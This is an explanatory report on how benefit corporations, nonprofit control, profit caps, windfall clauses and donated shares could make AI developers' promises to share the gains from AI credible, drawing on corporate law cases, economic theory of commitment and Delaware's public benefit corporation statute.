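# Benefit corporations and binding commitments to share the gains from AI

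## Companies, shareholders and the promise to share the gains from AI

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, has its own version, the public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have adopted this form. Both companies say that AI should benefit humanity as a whole, while raising money from investors who expect a return.

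Becoming a benefit corporation is one of several ways a company can bind itself to a promise to share the gains from AI. It can also let a nonprofit or a trust choose its board, cap what its investors earn, give shares to a charity, or sign a contract to hand over part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Each of these changes something about how an ordinary company works.

### Who owns a company and who runs it

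A company, or corporation in American usage, is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Shareholders put in money in exchange for shares, and a share normally carries two rights. The first is a residual claim, a right to whatever value remains once the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and anyone else with a fixed or capped claim. Shareholders collect on it through dividends or by selling their shares for more than they paid. The second is a control right, a legal power to decide something, which for most shareholders is a vote in the election of directors.

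The directors form the board, which hires and fires the chief executive, approves major deals and is responsible for the company's overall direction. Shareholders usually cannot overrule a decision they dislike, but they can vote the directors out, sell their shares, or sue.

Companies can separate voting power from financial stakes, and much of the unusual governance at AI companies consists of such splits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and otherwise nearly identical Class N shares with no votes, which mostly belong to business partners. A trust holds another class of shares that elects directors but earns nothing.

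A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding legal document it files with its state. It sets out the rights of each class of shares and the company's purpose. For most companies that purpose is any lawful business, but a PBC must also name a public benefit. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's original purpose from 2021, which was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In the 2026 filing, the purpose ends instead with "the long-term benefit of humanity". Changing a charter in Delaware usually requires a proposal from the board and then a majority vote of the shares, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

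Even so, a purpose in a charter has legal effect, unlike a slogan. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. The motto did not bind the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to those they serve. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for personal gain. Shareholders mostly enforce these duties, because they have standing, the legal right to bring this kind of claim before a court. In October 2026, union pension funds and other shareholders of Meta sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's directors in Delaware, which a Facebook user without shares could not have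 done. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that they want to stop a plan that, they allege, would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares while securing his voting control.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can charge for its work, run a surplus and own a company, but it must spend what it earns on its stated purpose and cannot pay out profits to the people who control it. Because it has no owners to enforce that purpose, the job falls mainly to the state's attorney general. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, describes this as in effect a contract with California and Delaware, in which OpenAI took on a specific mission and got the usual advantages of nonprofit status, such as tax exemption.

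A PBC is a for-profit company, though people sometimes mistake it for a nonprofit. It has shareholders with residual claims, and Willison points out that it does not have to file the annual public documents that the IRS requires of nonprofits.

### How far directors must serve shareholders' financial interests

Lawyers have argued over this for a century, usually starting with a lawsuit against the Ford Motor Company. By 1916 the company had a very large surplus. Henry Ford, who controlled it, stopped paying special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned a huge new plant. He said he wanted to employ more men and "spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". The company was sued by John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and had their own car company to finance.

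In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court sided with the Dodge brothers on the dividend and ordered Ford to pay out about $19 million. The judges wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and that directors may not set out to benefit others and treat that profit as incidental. But they refused to block the new plant, remarking that judges are not business experts, and they left the price of the cars alone. The legal scholar Lynn Stout later argued that the passage on profit was a side remark in a dispute between a controlling owner and minority shareholders, and that lawyers should stop treating it as a general rule.

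The judges' reluctance to second-guess the plant has mattered more in practice than what they wrote about profit. Courts now apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption will lose unless the decision had no rational business purpose, which gives directors generous protection. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball club complained that its president was losing money by refusing to install lights for night games, allegedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the club in the long run.

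Directors of an ordinary AI company can offer a free version of a chatbot, give money to charity or hold back a model they consider unsafe. Each of these can plausibly help the business later by attracting customers, improving its reputation or reducing lawsuits, and a court is unlikely to examine the decision much beyond that.

Directors get into trouble when they deny having a business reason for a decision. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, ran most advertisements for free, and its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, preferred this. The auction company eBay owned a little over a quarter of the shares. After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted several defences against eBay, including a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the holding of anyone who bought too many shares. They justified the pill as a way to preserve the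 site's public-service culture after their deaths.

The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down craigslist's shareholder rights plan in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Judge William Chandler wrote that "having chosen a for-profit corporate form", the directors had to accept the duties that come with it, and that they could not defend a policy whose admitted aim was to avoid maximizing the company's economic value for its stockholders. He did not order craigslist to start charging for advertisements. Under the ruling, directors can still do a good deal for the public if they present it as good business, but they have less room to do so if they openly put the public first.

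The law is strictest when directors sell control of the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the board of the cosmetics company Revlon had favoured one bidder over another, partly to protect the holders of the company's debt. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the board had decided to sell, the directors became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". They could serve other groups' interests only where doing so also helped the stockholders. After a sale for cash, the old shareholders no longer have a stake in the company, so directors can't justify a lower price by citing long-term benefits.

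### The sale of Twitter

For example, in April 2022 Twitter's directors agreed to sell the company to Elon Musk for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. That was 38% above the share price just before Musk revealed that he had been buying shares. When Musk tried to withdraw that summer, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told ABC News that the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public square because they doubted he would be fair. Gadinis said this was because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

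That is a fair account of the pressure on the board, though no court ruled on the point, and Delaware directors can turn down a bid they honestly think is too low. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas distributor, hold off a hostile cash offer on that ground. Twitter's directors could hardly have used the same defence, because their own advisers were telling them the price was high. They would have had no accepted way to argue that the price was good but the buyer was bad for the public.

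The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. They could therefore have considered Musk's likely conduct as well as the price he offered, but they could still have sold to him.

### What "broad distribution" can mean

Ford's phrase about spreading benefits closely resembles phrases used in AI. Frazier summarizes OpenAI's mission as building safe AI and making sure that its benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". It isn't obvious what that commits anyone to, because a company can distribute at least three different things.

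A company can distribute money, for instance by giving part of its profits or shares to charities or the public. It can distribute access by making the technology cheap, free or open for others to build on. Or it can distribute power by giving people a say in how the technology is developed and used. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its preparations for a public share sale in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a long post arguing that AI should be distributed broadly rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments. His argument is at least partly about power, and it is not a promise of money.

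A company could give every person on earth a free chatbot and still keep all the profit it makes from business customers. Its executives could also decide alone which questions the chatbot will refuse to answer and which governments may use it.

The distinction between sharing money, power and access matters for judging legal devices. Profit caps, donated shares and contracts to give away extreme profits all redistribute money. A nonprofit or trust that picks directors transfers power, but only to a few other people, without giving the public a say. Access still depends mostly on pricing and product design, which courts leave to directors.

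### Why AI sharpens the problem

Many companies have promised to do good, and usually little depends on the promise. AI developers differ first in how much outside money they need. Frazier recounts that OpenAI's leaders had concluded by 2019 that donations could not pay for frontier models, and they set up a for-profit arm to take investment. The sums have since grown enormously. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer once called xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

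Anthropic may still need more capital after its share sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before the sale. OpenAI also plans to go public, and it "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs, according to the analyst Nate Elliott, quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). A company that must keep raising money from investors cannot easily offer them worse terms than its rivals do.

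The size of the possible profits also makes a promise to share them harder to keep. Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). At that price, each one per cent of the company is worth $17.5 billion. Giving up a few per cent of a company's future is much easier for the founders of a small start-up than for people who buy shares at that valuation. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

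The promises also concern a distant and poorly understood future. OpenAI's mission is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In a letter of May 2025 that Frazier quotes, Altman admitted that in 2015 the founders "did not really know" how anyone would build it or use it. Promises made with so little knowledge tend to be vague, which makes them hard to enforce. There is also no agreed measure of benefit to humanity to set beside the profits that listed companies report every quarter. By the time a company has to keep its promise, it may have different directors and owners, with their own views on what the founders meant.

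### The main developers' legal forms in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only benefit corporations among the large American AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Google DeepMind and Meta simply as for-profit companies. xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation, according to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026). That may soon change, because SpaceX and Tesla were negotiating a merger in late November, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post drawing on the Financial Times.

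| Developer | Legal form |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation, under the control of a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit corporation in Texas |
| Google | For-profit limited liability company, owned by Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation |
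| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit corporation |

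## What makes a company's promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can expect a company to keep, because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the company worse off than keeping it. The definition does not require sincerity, so outsiders can safely rely on a selfish founder if a court would take more from him than he could gain by breaking his word. Sincerity may also not be enough, because an honest founder's successors could break the promise if nothing stops them.

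Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe that he won't pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who has seen the bet knows that the buyer would rather walk away.

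Companies make commitments like this whenever they sign a contract. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because, as Schelling put it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". If nobody could sue a company, lenders and customers would have only its word, and few would deal with it.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and reputation

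Cheap talk is a statement that someone can make and later abandon without losing anything. Sam Altman's June 2026 post about distributing AI broadly is close to cheap talk, because OpenAI would owe nobody anything if it changed course.

A costly signal is an act that requires too great a sacrifice for an insincere person to copy. A founder who turns down shares in her own company gives good evidence that she cares about something besides money. But turning them down does not limit what she can do later, and it is no evidence about her successor.

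Reputation restrains companies because one that expects to need people's trust again has a reason to keep its promises even when no court would enforce them. Schelling noted that this works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. The company must also care about the future business it would lose by breaking its promise, and under financial pressure it may stop caring.

### Time inconsistency

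Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) is the best-known account of why sincere promises fail. It is about governments. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build despite the announcement. Patents raise a similar difficulty. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

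The government in these examples is competent, and its goals don't change. In Kydland and Prescott's equations, the best plan made in advance includes a term for how the expected policy affects what people do beforehand. By the time the government has to act, people have already done their building or inventing, so that term drops out and a different policy looks best. Economists call the original plan time-inconsistent.

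A promise to share AI profits has the same structure. A start-up might promise the public a fifth of any extreme profits when its founders see a 1% chance of making $1 trillion. The expected cost of the promise is $2 billion. In return, the company may attract donors and idealistic researchers, and regulators may treat it more favorably. If the company does make $1 trillion, it will owe the public $200 billion, but it will already have received the researchers' work and the donors' money.

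The history of royal debt shows that reputation can fail to make a borrower keep its promises. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the early Stuart kings of England, short of money, extracted loans under threat. The Crown borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 in December 1609. A king who expects to borrow again should want a good reputation with lenders, but he cares much less about what they will think in ten years if he may lose a war and his throne. Rulers also reneged when they found a better source of funds. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

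After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to protect. Government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast take this as evidence that lenders had begun to believe the government's promises. England was also fighting an expensive war with France, which gave it more reason to borrow. But earlier kings had needed money badly too, and could not raise it on terms they would accept.

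An AI developer can't ignore a court as easily as a Stuart king could, but it faces similar pressures to break its promises. A developer that fears falling behind may value its reputation less than next year's computing power, and one with rich investors no longer needs the donors it made its first promises to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, arguing that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, however sincere they are. This seems too strong for small promises, which companies often keep to protect their reputations, but about right for a promise worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

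### The cost of refusing to pay

Suppose a company has promised to give away a share *s* of its profit *P*. Paying costs it *sP*. If it refuses, there is some chance *q* that someone will enforce the promise and make it pay a penalty *F*, which here means everything it hands over after losing, including the original debt. Refusing also costs it *R* in lost reputation. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise if

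*q* × *F* + *R* ≥ *s* × *P*

A company that promises 20% of its profit and earns $1 trillion in a year, far more than any company ever has, owes $200 billion. If breaking the promise would cost it $50 billion in lost reputation, the expected penalty must be at least $150 billion to keep breaking it from being profitable. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the penalty itself must be at least $300 billion.

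That is 50% more than the debt, and ordinary contract law would not provide it. A court would normally order the company to pay the $200 billion it owed, plus interest, and American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that set a penalty far above the real loss. Ignoring interest, refusing to pay would then cost the company an expected $150 billion, $50 billion less than paying. With a penalty no larger than the debt, the company keeps its promise only if the chance of enforcement is at least 75%.

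Another weakness of a penalty fixed in dollars is that it doesn't grow with profits, as the debt does. The table uses the same 50% chance of enforcement and $50 billion for reputation.

| Profit | Sum due | Expected cost of refusing, with a fixed $300 billion penalty | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
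| $2 trillion | $400 billion | $200 billion | $700 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $1.9 trillion |

The fixed penalty works up to $1 trillion but fails above that, where the public has the most to gain. A penalty set as a multiple of the debt would grow with it, but would have to approach twice the debt as profits grew. No penalty can take more than the company has, and the chance of enforcement may fall as the company gets richer and can spend more on lawyers and lobbying.

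This condition is meant to hold even if the directors don't care about keeping the promise for its own sake. Directors who do care would need a smaller penalty, or none, but to rely on that, outsiders would have to know who the directors will be when the money is due.

A company can avoid most of this by handing over shares in advance. If a company worth $1 billion gives a charity a fifth of its shares, it gives up $200 million. If it later earns $1 trillion, the charity already owns its fifth, so the directors have no separate payment to refuse. The charity must receive any dividend on the same terms as other holders of the same class of shares. To get the stake back, the company would have to take property from a shareholder with standing to sue.

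The charity still faces risks. If the company doubles its number of shares to raise money, the charity's stake falls from a fifth to a tenth. Directors can also reinvest profits for years instead of paying dividends. But the arrangement doesn't depend on threatening the company with a $300 billion penalty.

### Why people trust nonprofits

Another way to make a promise believable is to reduce what the promiser could gain by breaking it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this idea in 1980 to explain why nonprofits exist, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) calls his account the leading economic theory on the question. Someone who pays to feed people in a distant country cannot see whether the food arrives, so the owner of an ordinary company could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit cannot pay out its profits to the people who control it, so they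 have less reason to cheat. Hansmann called the problem contract failure, meaning that a contract cannot ensure the buyer gets what she paid for.

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the argument into a model. An entrepreneur first chooses whether her firm will be a nonprofit. She then sells a product and collects payment before deciding how good the product will be. Customers cannot prove poor quality in court. Cutting quality saves her money but also harms her personally, such as by damaging her reputation or troubling her conscience.

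If the firm is for-profit, the entrepreneur keeps every dollar she saves by lowering quality. If it is a nonprofit, she can spend that dollar only on perks like a nicer office or longer holidays, which are worth *d* dollars to her, with *d* less than one. Suppose lowering quality by one unit is as bad for her as losing *b* dollars. She will then keep lowering quality as long as the next unit saves more than *b* in a for-profit, or more than *b*/*d* in a nonprofit. If *b* is $60 and *d* is one half, those thresholds are $60 and $120.

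Customers expect better quality from a nonprofit and pay more for it. Even a completely selfish entrepreneur will therefore choose to run a nonprofit if the higher price makes up for having to take her profits as perks rather than cash. She gives up more as profits grow, so Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They add that the commitment is worthless if the entrepreneur can later convert the firm to a for-profit and keep the money. American law restricts such conversions, and they judged nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment", though they acknowledged some abuses.

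Other scholars doubt that the theory applies so broadly. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts contract failure as part of the explanation for nonprofits that serve donors but argues that applying it to those that serve customers causes confusion. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each gain from cheating. This objection has some merit. A manager weighs her gain against her risk, and a legal form that reduces the gain can also reduce the risk, because no shareholders are monitoring her.

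In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found signs that under such weak oversight, elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church, which had come to resemble workers' cooperatives. These institutions still did their basic jobs reasonably well, and he thought competition was probably the reason.

AI developers fit the theory badly. The nonprofits Hansmann describes can fund themselves through donations and sales, but a frontier AI developer needs investors. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recounts how OpenAI, which was meant to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", turned to a "capped-profit" structure to pay for computing power and talent. Glaeser and Shleifer's result on profitable firms suggests a similar outcome.

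Their model also assumes that the people who would be hurt by cheating are the firm's customers, employees or donors, who reward it for limiting its own ability to cheat. Most of the people OpenAI and Anthropic promise to benefit pay them nothing, so the companies can't charge them more for a more believable promise. Any commercial reward has to come indirectly, through recruits, regulators or customers who care about the promise.

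The assumption about perks is also doubtful. Perks such as comfortable offices have limited value to a hospital director, but the head of a leading AI company controls a technology that governments want, and may value that control more than cash. In the model, *d* could therefore be close to one or higher, in which case a ban on distributing profits would do little to reduce the incentive to cut corners.

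### Five tests for a promise

No legal form guarantees credibility, so each promise needs to be examined individually. The enforcement condition and the history of broken promises suggest five questions to ask.

1. Is the promise specific? In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling observed that it had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A company that promises to "benefit humanity" has the same freedom. A promise of 20% of audited profits above a stated sum leaves much less room for argument.

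2. Can outsiders observe a breach? Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies in 2025 on promises they had made two years earlier. The average was 52%, and OpenAI came top with 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. The public couldn't tell which.

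3. Who can enforce it? A beneficiary needs standing as well as a grievance, and "humanity" cannot go to court. Nor do AI companies have to justify their safety decisions before any outside forum, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A named enforcer solves part of the problem but may be open to a deal. In Schelling's example, the seller of the house could pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. A charity with the right to sue an AI company could likewise settle cheaply, especially if it depends on the company for money.

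4. Who can amend it? Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules for increasingly capable models, without consulting affected people, safety researchers or governments, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports. Outside observers called the change a significant weakening. Requiring a second body's consent helps only if that body wants to keep the promise. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, makes this point in a reply to North and Weingast: whether extra vetoes made governments more credible depended on how partisan interests lined up. If both a company's board and its shareholders would gain by deleting a promise from the charter, needing both votes protects the public very little.

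5. What does breaking it cost, and who bears the cost? A fine that the company pays falls on its shareholders, while the directors who decided to break the promise may keep their jobs. Losing office could deter them more than a much larger sum of the company's money.

### Permissions, duties, control rights and transfers

Legal devices also differ in what they create. A permission lets directors serve the public without having to justify every decision by its return to shareholders. A duty requires them to do something, or at least to consider it. A control right lets someone decide, for example by choosing the directors. A transfer moves money or property away from investors. Roughly, each depends less on the later goodwill of directors and investors than the one before.

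Benefit corporation status is among the less binding commitments a company can make. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that the status gives a company clearer legal standing to put public benefit first, even against shareholders' interests, but does not require it to involve the public. Directors must balance the public's interest against shareholders', which is much less demanding than a duty to pay a fixed sum, because a board can weigh both carefully and still favor shareholders.

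*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines a windfall clause as an early commitment by AI firms to donate a significant amount of any extremely large profits. The clause creates a duty to pay, but until the company earns those profits and pays, the public has only a promise, with the usual problems of enforcing one. Donating shares, by contrast, transfers ownership immediately, even if the shares are worth little at the time.

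| Device | What it mainly creates | What the outcome still depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit corporation | Permission, with a duty to balance interests | How directors use their discretion |
| Nonprofit or trust that elects directors | Control right | The independence and judgement of the people who hold it |
| Windfall clause | Duty to pay in future | Very large profits, and someone able to enforce payment |
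| Profit cap | Transfer of returns above a limit | Returns that exceed the cap, and a cap that nobody raises |
| Shares given to a charity or foundation | Transfer, plus a control right if the shares carry votes | Dilution, dividends and how the holder spends the money |

A stronger device in this sense is not always more useful. A charity that holds a fifth of an AI company's non-voting shares could become enormously rich but have no power over whether the company releases a dangerous model.

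## How benefit corporations and other forms change directors' duties

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 by adding eight short sections to its General Corporation Law. They are now sections 361 to 368, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The rest of Delaware corporate law applies to a PBC except where these sections change it, so shareholders can still elect the directors, collect any dividends and sue over self-dealing.

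### The stated benefit and the duty to balance

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This means a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests other than the shareholders as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects, and an AI developer can name building AI as its benefit. The benefit has no minimum size, and the company doesn't have to help the poor or the public at large.

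Under the balancing duty in Section 365, directors must manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The people affected can include many whom the charter never mentions, such as workers replaced by an AI system or residents beside a data center. The statute does not rank the three interests or give any of them a minimum weight.

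The law requires directors to balance the three interests, but courts examine that balance lightly, so both of Anthropic's descriptions of the law are fair. In its *Form S-1*, Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance" the interests. When it introduced its trust in 2023, it said the same law gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public's interests.

A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors must have looked at the relevant facts before voting, and must not stand to gain personally in a way that other shareholders don't. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict, so a director with $1 billion of stock can vote to put shareholders ahead of the public and still count as disinterested. The last requirement is the easiest to meet, because a plaintiff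 has to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision, not just that most would have chosen differently.

Directors are also unlikely to have to pay damages themselves. Delaware lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. In a company with such a clause, directors who get the balance wrong will normally pay nothing, and the most a court is likely to do is order the company to change course. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, objects that this protects the decisions that most need policing in a company with a mission. A company that agreed with him could add a sentence to its charter saying that a failure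 to balance counts as disloyalty or bad faith.

### The statement to shareholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

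The board therefore chooses the standard and judges whether the company has met it. An AI company's directors could choose the number of people using its free chatbot as their standard, and report success without mentioning who receives the profits. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard, although its charter or bylaws can require both.

OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University's law school, notes that the agreement sets no metrics, no method for choosing them and no external benchmark. OpenAI will therefore still decide what the report measures.

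### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance competing interests, and they need a minimum stake on the day they sue. The usual threshold is 2% of outstanding shares, which several shareholders can reach together. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares.

The difference is enormous for very large companies. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A 2% stake at that valuation is worth $30 billion. Since the shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, a plaintiff has needed only $2 million of stock, or 24,097 shares at the offering price.

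OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. It valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), so a plaintiff would need about $17 billion of its shares. Its nonprofit and Microsoft, which held 26% and 27% of the company after its October 2025 restructuring (Fortune, 2026), could easily meet that test, but a group of employees or smaller investors would struggle to.

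Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that Delaware sets no minimum stake for shareholders who sue an ordinary company's directors on the company's behalf. One share can be enough if the shareholder owned it when the disputed events took place. Suits over a neglected public benefit do require a minimum stake, so in an unlisted company they are harder to bring than suits over most other breaches of duty. This requirement also helps the public in one way, because it blocks suits by small shareholders who think the board has been too generous.

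Members of the public cannot sue on this ground. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. State attorneys general also do not supervise PBCs as they supervise charities. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the company's move away from nonprofit control, argued that if OpenAI had become a typical PBC with a separate charity, only shareholders would have had recourse against gross disregard of the mission.

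A shareholder might still sue for the public's sake. For example, a charitable foundation could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock so that it could sue. But it would have to pay its own lawyers, at least at first, and any benefit from winning would go mostly to other people. Shareholders who want higher profits have a stronger financial reason to sue.

### Joining and leaving

When Delaware introduced the PBC, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its outstanding shares to become one. In 2015 the legislature cut this to two-thirds. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) also required two-thirds for a PBC to leave the form, to rewrite its public benefit while remaining a PBC, or to merge into a company without an identical public benefit.

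Since July 16, 2020, a Delaware company has been able to become a benefit corporation with the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote, *Elimination of Statutory Barriers* (2021), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, reports. The law firm Faegre Drinker confirms that the legislature also lowered the vote needed to leave the form to a majority. Morrison Foerster notes that ordinary charter amendments and mergers require a majority too, so Delaware no longer has any special rule to keep a company in the form.

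The vote counts all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 70% of the shares vote, about 71% of the votes cast must favor leaving, compared with about 95% under the old rule. Before 2020, a founder or charity with 34% of the votes could keep a company in the form against everyone else's wishes, and now it would need half.

The legislature's main aim was to make it easier for companies to become PBCs. The old law required a high vote and also gave some shareholders who opposed the change a right of appraisal, meaning they could ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. This right often deterred companies from becoming PBCs, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020). The 2019 statute gave no matching right to shareholders who opposed giving up PBC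 status, even if they had invested because of the mission. The 2020 amendments removed the special appraisal right.

Goodwin describes a two-thirds vote to drop benefit corporation status as the norm in almost all states with benefit corporation laws, which makes Delaware one of the easier states to do it in. But a higher threshold doesn't help much when a few people hold most of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped the status within about a year.

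A company can add its own restrictions on changing its mission or legal form. OpenAI needs its nonprofit's written approval to change the mission statement in its charter, for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares. Anthropic's founders control a company whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Unless the charter sets further requirements, that share alone could provide the majority needed to give up benefit corporation status. The board would have to propose the change first, and a trust generally elects most of the board.

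### B Corps and the laws of other states

People often confuse benefit corporations with certified B Corps. A benefit corporation is a legal form under state law. A B Corp is a company that B Lab, a nonprofit, has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards, and it may or may not be a benefit corporation. B Lab can withdraw its certification, but it cannot order the company's directors to do anything. Delaware allows but does not require a public benefit corporation (PBC) to include a certification requirement in its charter or bylaws.

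More than 40 states and the District of Columbia have benefit corporation laws. The Grunin Center could confirm nearly 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 jurisdictions, including over 3,000 in Colorado. Delaware probably has a great many, but it doesn't publish a searchable list.

Many of the other states' laws follow a model statute that B Lab promoted. Under the model, a company must pursue a *general* public benefit, which is a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. It must also assess itself against an independent organization's standard and publish a report every year. Its directors must consider how their decisions affect workers, customers, communities and the environment, though they don't have to give any group priority. These requirements are stricter than Delaware's. The model also allows a company to use its charter or bylaws to give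 outsiders the right to sue to enforce the public benefit. An AI developer under such a law could give that right to a charity or an association of users. Delaware's section 367 doesn't allow this, because every plaintiff must own shares.

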